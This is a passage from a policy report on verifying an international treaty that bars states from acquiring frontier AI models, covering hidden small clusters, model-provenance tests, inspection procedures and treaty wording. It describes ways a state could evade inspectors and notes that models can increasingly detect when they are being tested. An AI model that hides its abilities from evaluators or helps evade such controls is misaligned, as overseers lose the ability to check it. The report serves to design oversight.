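For the second case, 5% of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for V3 is about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$. Chips tend to run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so the true figure could be above or below the limit.

Capability is the best basis for the ban, but inspectors can assess it only if they have access to the model. A seven-hour run on 16 chips is almost undetectable from outside, and the download that came before it looks like millions of others. Computation should therefore remain a secondary criterion that triggers a report. The draft already partly combines the two. For runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, its technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

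The treaty should explicitly cover fine-tuning released models, because neither "manufacture" nor "acquire" clearly does. Forbidding anyone to produce a model above the treaty's threshold "by training or modifying any model, whatever its source" would be enough. The ban would also apply whatever the training material, which may well be text distilled from a stronger model.

### Publication as a transfer to everyone

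Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". A developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model gives them to everyone, including every forgoing state. The text of Article I does not require the giver to know who receives the weapon, but it was written in 1968 without downloads in mind. A developer could still object that a transfer needs a particular recipient and that it only put files on a website. An AI treaty should therefore state that making weights available to the public is a transfer. It should not borrow the exemption for published technology in China's draft export rules, because a holder could then arm an ally by publishing the model.

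The duty should fall mainly on publishers, because there are few of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, while the number of people who might download one has no practical limit. Publishers can also test a model before release, while they can still change or withhold it. After release, the licence is almost the only control left. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a licence that the company wrote itself, which would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

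Models below the line are harder to deal with, because publishing one does not give anyone a forbidden model. But if a few weeks of training would take it across the line, the publisher has given every forgoing state most of a frontier model. The publisher should have to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss and test the most dangerous version that a capable team can make. The treaty would have to specify how much effort publishers must put in, or they will try half-heartedly and report that the model stayed below the line. A budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP would not cost much. At the draft's rate it is about 28,000 chip-hours, or $56,000 at $2 an hour, and perhaps two or three times that at typical efficiency.

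Inspectors from a rival holder state could repeat the exercise in a declared facility before approving a release, but they cannot test against methods that do not exist yet. The approved model therefore has to be weaker than the line by some margin, and K3's 57 points in three months suggest the margin for hacking would have to be large.

Such a rule would sacrifice some of the benefits of open models. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model complete with its data and training code. No provider was offering these people what they needed. Open weights matter especially to states that have promised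 not to build a frontier model. A state in that position that has seen a provider switch off two models overnight has good reason to want one it can run itself.

Most of Mozilla's examples are far below any threshold an agreement is likely to set, and the phone model is small enough to fit on the handset. They are a strong argument against a general ban on open release, but they only weakly support publishing a frontier model. The better argument for publishing one is that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time. If closed models find a software flaw six months before open ones can, the software's owners may fix it in that time. This assumes that the owners get access to the closed models and act on the results, and that the lag does not shrink.

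The main argument against release is that it is permanent. A provider that discovers a dangerous skill in a hosted model can block it the same day, but a publisher cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Restraint by one publisher also achieves little. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, more than the version of K3.1 Pro from which Moonshot had removed the hacking data, so anyone who wanted the skill could download DeepSeek's model instead. A common limit would address this better than voluntary restraint, though governments have been reluctant to impose one. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

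On balance, the treaty should set a publication limit some margin below the line, allowing the release of models up to that limit and forbidding it above. If a publisher outside the agreement releases a frontier model anyway, states that forgo frontier models should treat it like a leaked one, with the same duty to report and delete copies.

### Copies from before the ban

Some models will probably already be on millions of drives when a new agreement takes effect. If negotiators set the threshold below Kimi K3.1 Pro, every state that has downloaded it, along with many companies and students, would possess a forbidden model on the first day. The treaty could require them to delete it, but nobody could check that they had, so the ban would begin with many breaches that everyone had agreed to ignore.

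Scher and colleagues mean to limit only changes to released models, but their memory limit would also let inspectors restrict the use of the largest ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 H100s to run at half a byte per weight, so anyone running it at that precision would need a declared facility, where inspectors could forbid it. Owners could avoid this by compressing the model to about three and a half bits per weight, at some loss of quality. Forbidding its use would also take a useful tool away from the hospitals and firms that rely on it, and would do nothing about smaller models.

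It is simpler to set the line above the best model already public, with room for what fine-tuning can add. This permits the capabilities those models have, which are already publicly available. If one of the models has a skill that the parties can't accept, they can list that model by name, bar it from declared facilities and acknowledge that copies will survive elsewhere. A state could keep and modify its copy of any other model published before the ban, and would be in breach only if the modified model crossed the line.

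The draft's cut-off for exempt models is the day the agreement enters into force. The NPT took 20 months from signature to entry into force, and at the 2026 pace of releases, 20 months is several generations of models. Developers would have a strong reason to publish their best work before the cut-off, and forgoing states would have a strong reason to download it. The cut-off should therefore be the day the parties announce the talks, and the holder states should promise to publish nothing stronger while they negotiate.

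## Finding a model when its acquisition was missed

A forgoing state may acquire a model unnoticed, but it can't use the files until it runs them. Inspectors can hardly search for the files, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. The chips needed to run the model are easier to look for, because they take up space and draw power, and their sales leave records. A search would normally start with a suspicion. Inspectors would then locate the hardware, find out what it runs, and identify the model.

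### Suspicion and the people who know

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, goes through 28 ways of checking a ban on AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. That judgement carries over only partly to a stolen model, because far fewer people need to know about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 people credited with work on GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Perhaps ten people could run a finished copy. If each person in the know has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

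$$1 - 0.99^{287} \approx 94\% \quad \text{for a project the size of GPT-4, and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$$

for the stolen copy. Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably catch a small deployment.

A treaty can make people who know about a hidden model more likely to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI inspectors would probably collect no penalties, so member states would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, which makes it harder for a state to silence those employees. A state hiding a stolen model will not introduce inspectors to the few people who run it, but the inspectors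 may still meet the analysts who read its output or the technicians who installed the servers.

Interviews can also produce evidence that people did not intend to reveal. Inspectors could ask a data centre's technicians separately which models they run, when the files arrived and who brought them, and compare the answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though few witnesses will speak freely in front of an official. Polygraphs would not help much, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

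Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium as cases where governments' intelligence helped the IAEA. States with weak intelligence services would have to rely on the great powers, which at least have good reason to watch each other's allies.

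A sudden improvement in a state's software or hacking abilities may also arouse suspicion. Scher treats an unexplained gain in a model's abilities as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, partly because models can increasingly detect when somebody is testing them. A state would also probably keep a stolen model for internal use, where outsiders could not test it.

### The limit of 16 chips

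The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning any cluster whose chips together can perform more than about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second or have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network. States would have 120 days to move clusters over the limit into declared facilities and would update their registers at least every 90 days.

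Whether inspectors can find a cluster that a state has hidden depends largely on its size. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher describes clusters of fewer than eight chips as effectively undetectable. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier for offshore clusters, 16 chips draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than some public car chargers.

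Sales records will not account for every chip either. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for

$$\frac{100{,}000}{16} = 6{,}250$$

clusters at the limit.

Under the draft, a party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, so inspectors need good tips. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block one to protect an ally. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that nobody has used it.

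The 24 hours are less of a problem for hardware than for files. Officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, and two servers weighing more than 100 kilograms each are hard to smuggle out. But the staff could send the weights elsewhere over the network and wipe the drives within hours. Inspectors would then find only a lawful number of chips. They should therefore be able to cut the site's outside connections as soon as the Council approves the inspection, and the treaty should treat wiping a drive after that as a breach in itself.

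### What an undeclared cluster can do

The 16-H100 limit works fairly well against training, since 16 H100s would need about 24 years to repeat the $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run of the hypothetical trillion-weight model. It works badly against a state that already has the weights, because the state can run the model on two ordinary eight-chip servers without declaring anything. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,000 of the servers' combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, leaving 280 for the text it is working on.

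At the speed per chip assumed earlier for a sealed copy, the cluster can produce up to 8,000 tokens a second, or about 690 million a day. Long jobs reduce this, because the model has to keep the whole text of each one in memory. If each token takes up 70 kilobytes and an agent searching a large program for flaws needs 200,000 tokens at once, each agent uses 14 gigabytes and the cluster has room for 20 agents. At 50 tokens a second each, they would write about 86 million tokens a day.

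Twenty agents looking for flaws in a neighbour's software day and night are a serious threat, and the same cluster could translate intercepted messages in bulk. But it could not serve a whole government, since a million officials using 10,000 tokens a day each would need 10 billion tokens a day, or about 15 such clusters. It also could not retrain all of the model's weights in the ordinary way, which takes about 11 times the cluster's memory. The state would have the model more or less as it was when it was stolen, while the holder's models went on improving.

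The state could set up those 15 clusters separately, because copies of a model that serve different ministries don't need to be connected. The draft forbids states from breaking up a large cluster to avoid declaring it, but a state that bought 15 small ones from the start could argue that it never broke one up. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by counting scattered chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them. A ban on acquisition should do the same, at least for chips that belong to a government.

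Lowering the limit would help less than one might expect. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model fits into 500 gigabytes if the state rounds its weights to half a byte each. The limit covers only the memory of AI chips, so the state could also keep part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory and accept slower answers. A larger model is harder to fit under the limit, but the limit cannot keep every frontier model off undeclared hardware.

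### Finding out what the chips are running

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. They designed these layers for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. The last column of the table shows how each layer would apply to a single stolen copy of a model.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Use against one stolen copy |
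|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Current versions probably too easy to hack | Good, but only on chips that have them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware | Good, but only on chips inspectors know about |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems | Poor, because the copy is too small to notice |
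| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready | Uncertain, since few people know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready | Uncertain, since few people know |
| National intelligence | Governments spy | Already in use | Uncertain |

Physical sensors could miss a stolen copy even in a declared facility. If they can account for the activity of 10,000 chips to within 1%, they could still miss the activity of 100 chips, enough to run six copies of the trillion-weight model.

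The technical layers would also take time to build. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once. They estimated that engineers could take under two years to design and test a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, for example by saving snapshots of its memory. Engineers could then fit the device to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms they examined needed years of research. Those two years have passed, and in 2026 Scher still listed chip-use verification among the methods that need significant research. An agreement that started tomorrow would therefore depend on physical access and human sources.

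Replacing the chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million new H100s would cost $120 billion. New chips might also have security flaws of their own.

A ban on new training is much easier to verify than a ban on using an existing model, because running a model takes only a few chips and sends out little more than text. Scher points out that monitoring what models are used for gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all relevant clusters.

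Checking data centres only for training does little against model theft. Under Scher and Thiergart's most promising method for distinguishing training from inference, inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently carry out a large training run together. However, a group of 128 H100s has about ten terabytes of memory, enough to run eight or more copies of a stolen trillion-weight model. Inspectors who checked only for training would report that the facility was doing permitted work.

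Inspectors therefore have to find out which model the chips are running. One of Scher's proposals would let chips run only models on an approved list. An inspector can calculate a checksum, a short code that depends on every bit of a file, and compare it with the code for the registered weights. Any change to the weights produces a different code, so an operator would have to register each modified version, and inspectors could examine its origins then. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the operator's logged requests on the registered model to detect whether the operator had used a different one, as in the earlier check for weights hidden in a service's answers.

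Scher warns that similar controls on films and software have a poor record, and that AI chips' proprietary software makes it hard to confirm what the chips are running. The approved list also cannot be enforced on the two servers in the basement unless somebody finds them.

### Copy, descendant or independent work

If inspectors find an unregistered model whose checksum matches that of a holder's model, it is a copy. A thief can defeat this comparison by changing a single weight, so inspectors also need provenance tests, which look for similarities suggesting that two models share an origin.

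Researchers disagree on which models count as derived from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if someone made it by training another model further or rounding that model's weights. *Stemma* (2026) also includes distilled models, which may have none of the original's weights. A treaty should treat distilled models separately, since a state that distilled a model may never have had a copy of it. Inspectors would look for distillation with the watermark tests and training records described earlier.

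A provenance test on outputs needs only answers from the suspect model. In a 2025 method by Nikolic and colleagues, the inspector gives the same prompts to the suspect and the possible original and counts how often they continue the text in the same way. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the inspector measures their agreement too and checks whether the suspect's is significantly higher.

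*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 160 models made by further training 16 open-weight models. The method linked 146 of them (91%) to the right original. It raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons between the same 160 models and the wrong originals. The models had undergone ordinary fine-tuning or training on human preferences, so the resemblance usually survives both kinds of training.

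The developers of those 160 models had publicly stated each model's origin and had no reason to disguise it. A state that stole a model would have a reason to disguise it, and could test each disguise against the published methods before inspectors arrived. The figure for false alarms is also less reliable than 2,400 pairs would suggest, because the pairs reuse the same models many times.

*Stemma* provides a harder set of cases, with merged and distilled models as well as fine-tuned ones, and compares methods at a false alarm rate of 1%. But it has only 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% rate means about seven false alarms, and there are too few pairs to show that a method's rate is below 0.1%. Its largest models have 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

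If inspectors have the suspect model's weights, they can compare them directly with the original's. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a descendant's weights stay close to the original's, while the weights of two models trained from different random starting points have almost nothing in common. The comparison shows that two models are related but not which came first, so a state could claim that the original's holder had copied the state's model.

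*Witness Overlap* adds a third model from the same family to settle the order. Suppose that two developers fine-tune the same parent for different purposes. Seen from the parent, the two sets of changes point in almost unrelated directions. Seen from one child, the way to the parent and the way to the other child both start by undoing the first child's training, so they point in more similar directions. If the changes are equally large and exactly at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them is 0 at the parent, but at the child it is

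$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The method therefore picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. On 176 models, including the originals, 95.3% of its decisions were correct.

Inspectors would face a harder case if a holder's developer had built its frontier model on an open-weight model that the forgoing state had also downloaded and trained. The two models would then be siblings, related even though nobody stole anything. The *Witness Overlap* method can also help distinguish siblings from a parent and child, but its balanced accuracy there is only 82.4%, so it is wrong about one time in six, which is too often to support an accusation of theft.

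Neither government will want to hand over its model's weights for such a comparison. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which inspectors supply and operate the computers while the state whose data is inside monitors everything that leaves. For a provenance test, the holder and the suspected state would both have to guard the building, and only the result should leave. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a related approach with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which chips run an agreed test without revealing either side's data. Inspectors would still have to copy the weights from the machines in use, since the suspected state might otherwise submit a different model.

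### How often an alarm is right

Testing many models runs into the same problem as screening accounts for distillation, since most alarms can be false when few of the models are forbidden copies. Suppose that a region's data centres run 1,000 unregistered models, of which five descend from a frontier model. A test that catches 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others will on average flag 4.5 of the five and about ten of the 995 innocent models. The share of alarms that are right is

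$$\frac{5 \times 0.9}{5 \times 0.9 + 995 \times 0.01} = \frac{4.5}{14.45} \approx 31\%.$$

More than two-thirds of accusations would be false. With the error rates that Li, Zeng and colleagues found for the output test, about 92% of alarms would be right. But one false alarm in 2,400 trials is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, even if the trials were independent. At that rate, about 70% of alarms would be right.

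A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If a weights test with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate confirms an alarm from the output test, the chance that the alarm is correct rises from 31% to about 98%. Repeating the output test with new prompts would help much less, since a legitimate model that resembles the frontier model on one set of prompts will probably resemble it on the next.

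Having other grounds for suspicion helps just as much. If tips lead inspectors to 20 models and half of them are descendants, about 99% of the alarms from the first test alone will be correct. Inspectors should therefore use provenance tests mainly on models they already have some reason to suspect.

They also need to set the error rate in advance. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for offering no guaranteed limit on false attributions. Its method produces a list of possible ancestors and lets the user choose the error rate. In one example with two true relatives among 50 candidates and the error rate set at 5%, the method achieved 96% coverage with an average list of 2.1 models. A list suits models with several ancestors, but a 5% error rate is far too high for an accusation between governments.

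### Possession and route

A state with a forbidden model on its servers may have stolen it, bought it or downloaded a leaked copy, and the files may be identical in all three cases. How the state acquired the model determines who else is responsible, such as a developer that sold it or a holder state that failed to guard it. Evidence that a state has the model is often little help in working out how it was acquired, as the table shows.

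| Evidence | What it can prove about possession | What it can prove about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Only that the state could run a model | Nothing |
| Match between weights | The state has the model or a relative of it | Rules out training from scratch, but not theft, purchase or a leak |
| Match between answers from a remote service | Somebody is running the model or a relative of it | Very little, since the weights may be in another country |
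| Mark that the holder put in one copy | The state has that copy | Which customer or data centre it came from |
| Holder's security logs or sales accounts | That the files left, but not that the state still has them | Theft or sale |
| The state's own training records | That it made the model | Training from scratch, distillation or fine-tuning |
| Data-centre technician | Where the model runs | Perhaps who delivered it |
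| Intelligence officer or buyer | Often not where it is now | How the state got it |
| Intercepted messages | Either, if they are specific | Either, if they are specific |

Training records can help show whether a state trained a model itself or acquired it. A developer that trained its own model should have copies from many stages of the run, together with the data and code. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could repeat randomly chosen segments of the training and check that each arrives at roughly the next saved copy. Someone who stole only the finished weights would not have these records. They might be able to fake them, so inspectors would need further checks, and research on those is unfinished. If the model is above the line, even genuine records are no defence, because the state has then broken the ban on building one.

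When a company has the model, inspectors also have to work out whether the company's government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the violation. A government or cloud provider can usually notice a problem on its own territory or machines before international inspectors do. If it reports the model promptly, it was probably not complicit, while a long silence suggests that it was. Silence is not proof, however, since a government may not have known about two servers in a company's back room.

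A guilty state's simplest response is to refuse access to the machine. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a serious violation when a state refuses, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. When the evidence is ambiguous, they propose escalating gradually from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring and a temporary shutdown of the cluster. A state hiding a copy can move it during any of these steps, so inspectors should secure the drives before asking for an explanation.

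## Drafting the prohibition and testing it on cases

A ban on acquisition has to cover theft, purchase, training abroad, distillation and fine-tuning, and should ideally cover routes nobody has thought of yet. There are four main ways to write such a ban.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare catch-all | A forgoing state shall not make or otherwise acquire a frontier model. |
| Closed list | A forgoing state shall not train a frontier model at home or abroad, steal or buy one, or produce one by distillation or fine-tuning. |
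| Catch-all with an illustrative list | A forgoing state shall not make or otherwise acquire a frontier model by any means, including theft, purchase and distillation. |
| Ban on possession and use | A forgoing state shall not possess or use a frontier model. |

The bare catch-all comes from the middle part of the NPT's Article II, and the ban on possession and use is close to Miotti's draft treaty. To compare only the wording, we assume that all four treaties define a frontier model as one that exceeds either a computation limit or a capability limit, and that each state is responsible for what its companies do.

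### How interpreters would read each form

Most treaty disputes never reach a court, so foreign ministry officials usually interpret the text. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), they must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which states based these rules, adds that the context includes the preamble and any annexes. Officials must also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. They may use the negotiating record only to confirm a meaning, or when the text is still obscure or leads to an absurd result.

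"Acquire" ordinarily means "come to have", so "otherwise acquire", without further qualification, covers a stolen model as well as a bought one. The NPT negotiators' silence about theft matters less than it might seem, because a treaty's text takes priority over its negotiating records, which the International Law Commission thought were often incomplete or misleading.

According to the International Law Commission, if a clause has two possible meanings and only one lets the treaty work, good faith requires adopting that one. This rule helps answer a thief who argues that copying a file acquires nothing because the owner still has it. But the Commission also cites the International Court of Justice's warning that interpreters may not revise a treaty in the name of making it effective. Stretching "acquire" to cover keeping a copy would come close to such a revision, especially since the biological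 and chemical weapons conventions use a separate verb, "retain", for keeping.

A closed list clearly covers the routes it names but is weak against any other. When a text mentions some things, lawyers often infer that it excludes similar things it omits, a canon called *expressio unius* or *a contrario* reasoning. *A Contrario Interpretation in the Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* (Yusuf and Peat, 2017) describes a 1931 case about whether Lithuania had to reopen a disused railway. One provision of the relevant convention guaranteed traffic on a river and did not mention railways. The judges took this as confirmation that Lithuania had kept its right to restrict traffic on its railways.

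A forgoing state could use the same argument if it found a sixth route. For example, it might average the weights of several lawful open-weight models and get a frontier model without having stolen, bought, trained, distilled or fine-tuned anything.

The argument does not always succeed. Yusuf, then vice-president of the International Court of Justice, and Peat find that judges have mostly used it to support a reading they had already reached from the text and context. The court rejected the argument in *Alleged Violations of Sovereign Rights and Maritime Spaces in the Caribbean Sea* (2016). Colombia had given a year's notice that it was leaving a treaty under which other states could sue it. The treaty said that leaving would not affect cases begun before the notice, so Colombia argued that leaving must block cases begun afterwards, including one that Nicaragua filed just before the year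 ended. The court reasoned that, on that reading, most of the treaty would have stopped applying during the notice period.

The other canon, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), limits general words that follow a list to things like those listed. Suppose a clause forbids "theft, purchase, licensing or other acquisition". Every item on the list involves getting somebody else's finished model, so a state that trained its own model on the answers of a rival's model could argue that "other acquisition" does not cover distillation. The International Law Commission regarded many such maxims as optional guides and called interpretation "to some extent an art, not an exact science", so a drafter cannot know in advance whether a reader will apply them.

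Drafters can protect a catch-all from both canons by putting the general words first and stating that the list does not limit them. Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) has the usual phrase, "without limiting the generality of the foregoing", before a list of regulations the cabinet may make. In an AI treaty, the list would settle the known cases and the general words would cover new ones, such as the averaged model.

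A ban on possession and use applies however a state obtained the model. But a state does not breach it until it has the model, so the ban does not cover a failed theft or a campaign to collect training data. The word "use" also covers a hospital's subscription to a model. And a state that controls a model on a foreign server may deny that it possesses the model.

The NPT's negotiators relied on assurances instead of closing a gap in the text. Articles I and II do not stop non-nuclear-weapon states from helping countries outside the treaty get the bomb, and in September 1967 Egypt proposed banning such help. According to Shaker, the United States and the Soviet Union replied that they would regard it as a violation anyway, and that Article III already required safeguards on nuclear material supplied to non-nuclear-weapon states. Shaker values the assurances but thinks they do not replace an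 express prohibition. The United States had itself told its allies that the treaty dealt "only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". If the parties to an AI treaty agree on what a clause means, they should record that meaning in an annex, which every later reader will have to take into account.

### Who is bound

At the same time, Egypt proposed that nuclear-weapon states be responsible for private companies. Its delegate argued that firms independent of any government played a large part in the arms industry, and that a treaty this important should not depend on differences between national laws. Nigeria proposed a similar duty for all parties, with or without nuclear weapons.

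The Soviet delegate answered that Articles I and II already covered every possible recipient, including private ones. This did not address Egypt's concern, which was about companies that might supply weapons. The American delegate relied on the US government's control of nuclear weapons work to argue that the treaty needed to cover only what governments undertook. Egypt did not insist. Shaker reports that the legal scholar George Fischer thought both amendments should have been included because private companies' role in the nuclear industry was growing.

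The American answer does not work for an industry of private companies like AI. It is also unsafe to rely on Shaker's view that states would be responsible for them anyway, because international lawyers now generally hold that a state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed the company, adopted the conduct as its own, or neglected a duty to prevent it. The treaty therefore has to create that duty. Nigeria's version is the better model because companies in states that forgo frontier models will be the ones trying to acquire them.

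The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) created a duty of this kind for weapons of mass destruction. Every state must have laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to attempt, assist or finance any of these acts. States must also secure such items and control their export. All 15 Council members voted in favour (UN Security Council meeting record, 2004).

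The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which, unlike a treaty, allows it to impose obligations on states that have not agreed to them. According to the British think tank Chatham House, states must treat such a resolution as valid unless a court such as the International Court of Justice rules otherwise. The parties to an AI treaty could ask the Council for a similar resolution to cover companies in countries that have not joined, though any permanent member could veto it.

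A drafter should not copy the resolution's definition of a non-state actor, which excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. That exclusion makes sense for weapons, because the NPT and the other treaties already govern what a state authorises. In an AI treaty, it would let a government exempt a company from the criminal law by licensing it.

Canada's chemical weapons act avoids this problem. Under it, "no person shall" develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain such a weapon, and it binds the state as well as private persons. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 500,000 Canadian dollars. Each day an offence continues counts as a separate offence, a rule that would work well against a company that knowingly keeps a stolen model. The act also covers Canadian citizens and permanent residents abroad, but not companies abroad, which a law on AI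 models would have to add.

An AI treaty should bind its member states and require each to ban any person or company from the same acts. A state that failed to pass such a law could not use the gap as an excuse, because the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* bars a party from citing its own law to justify a breach.

### What a state has to know

A treaty can make a breach depend on what the state wanted, on what it knew, or on neither. Lawyers call the last option strict liability.

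Drafters often don't specify whether a person must know they are breaking a ban to be guilty of it. Canada's act penalises a person who "knowingly" misleads an inspector or "wilfully" obstructs one, but its main ban has no such word. A reader could infer from the contrast that a person can commit the main offence without knowing it. Canadian courts would probably reject that reading, since they presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. Readers of a treaty have no such presumption to rely on, so drafters should specify in the text whether the ban requires knowledge.

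Strict liability is simple to apply and suits an activity that people can measure beforehand. A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so exceeding the limit should be a breach regardless of intent. Strict liability would do harm if it applied to a copy that turns up on a server, because the state would already be in breach when it found the files and would have to admit the breach to report them.

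A test of purpose avoids that injustice, but purpose is hard to prove, and a state could always say that it wanted the model for medical research. Attempts have to be judged by purpose, since an attempt is an act aimed at a result. For completed acquisitions, knowledge is the better test, if it includes what the state should have known. Otherwise ministers could arrange not to be told. If an undeclared model has been running on a government's machines for a month, inspectors should presume that the government knew unless it proves otherwise.

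The hardest case is a laboratory whose model turns out to be much better than anyone expected. Scher and colleagues wanted their draft to prevent even the accidental creation of superintelligence, so it bars activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Under the draft, a party that discovers a training run above the limits must report and halt it. The same rule is sensible for a forgoing state that gets an unexpected result, and the state should be in breach only if it carries on or keeps the model.

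National law should require actual knowledge or recklessness before an individual can be imprisoned, so that a technician who backs up a folder without knowing what it contains is protected.

### A sample clause

The following text is this report's own example of a catch-all with an illustrative list. It does not come from any treaty or published draft. "Control" here means being able to copy the model's files out or having the final say over which requests it answers.

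> 1. A forgoing state shall not make, receive or otherwise acquire a frontier model, or control over one, in any place or by any means, with or without the consent of its holder, or attempt to do so.
> 2. Paragraph 1 covers, among other acts:
>    - copying a frontier model's weights, even if encrypted;
>    - obtaining the weights, or control over the model, by purchase, gift, licence or ownership of a company;
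>    - training a frontier model on chips in another state;
>    - using another model's outputs, from any source, to produce a frontier model;
>    - training or modifying a released model so that it becomes a frontier model.
> 3. A forgoing state shall not retain a frontier model. If it discovers one on its territory or under its control, it shall stop any use, report the model within three days, and delete it once inspectors have recorded it. A state that does so is not in breach for having received or made the model unknowingly.
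> 4. Each forgoing state shall prohibit and prevent the same acts by every person and company on its territory, and by its nationals and companies elsewhere. No party shall help anyone to commit them, or allow persons or companies on its territory to do so.
> 5. A state is in breach of paragraph 1 if it knew or should have known what it was acquiring. Training above the computation limit is always a breach.
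> 6. The only exceptions are ordinary hosted access, storage by an operator who cannot read the files, evidence that police hold under the inspectors' seal, and training by a holder state's developer in a declared facility.

The treaty has an open-ended list of prohibited acts and an exhaustive list of exceptions. *A contrario* reasoning therefore strengthens the prohibition, since anything not listed as an exception remains forbidden.

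Governments will argue over every item on an illustrative list. If they include training abroad in one draft and delete it from the next, a developer's lawyers will later cite the deletion as proof that the treaty allows training abroad. The negotiators can prevent this by recording why they deleted it. According to Shaker, when Egypt asked for a ban on transferring nuclear weapons "in any form whatsoever", both superpowers refused, saying that Article I already covered every form. Their refusal therefore supports a wide reading of the article.

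### Four cases

In each of these cases, the state, company or laboratory concerned belongs to a forgoing state.

| Case | Bare catch-all | Closed list | Sample clause | Ban on possession and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company rents chips abroad, starts from an open model and trains it on a rival's outputs | Probably a breach | Breach if one item fits | Breach | Breach once the model crosses the line |
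| A ministry finds leaked weights on its servers | Probably no breach, even if it keeps them | No breach | Breach only if it knew earlier, or fails to report and delete them | Breach at once if liability is strict |
| A state keeps an encrypted copy overseas | Breach if it got the copy after the treaty took effect | The same, if the accuser can also prove the route | Breach | Open to dispute |
| A laboratory reaches the same capability unaided | Breach, unless "make" requires purpose | Breach, unless "train" requires purpose | Breach if it aimed for the line or keeps the model | Breach at once if liability is strict |

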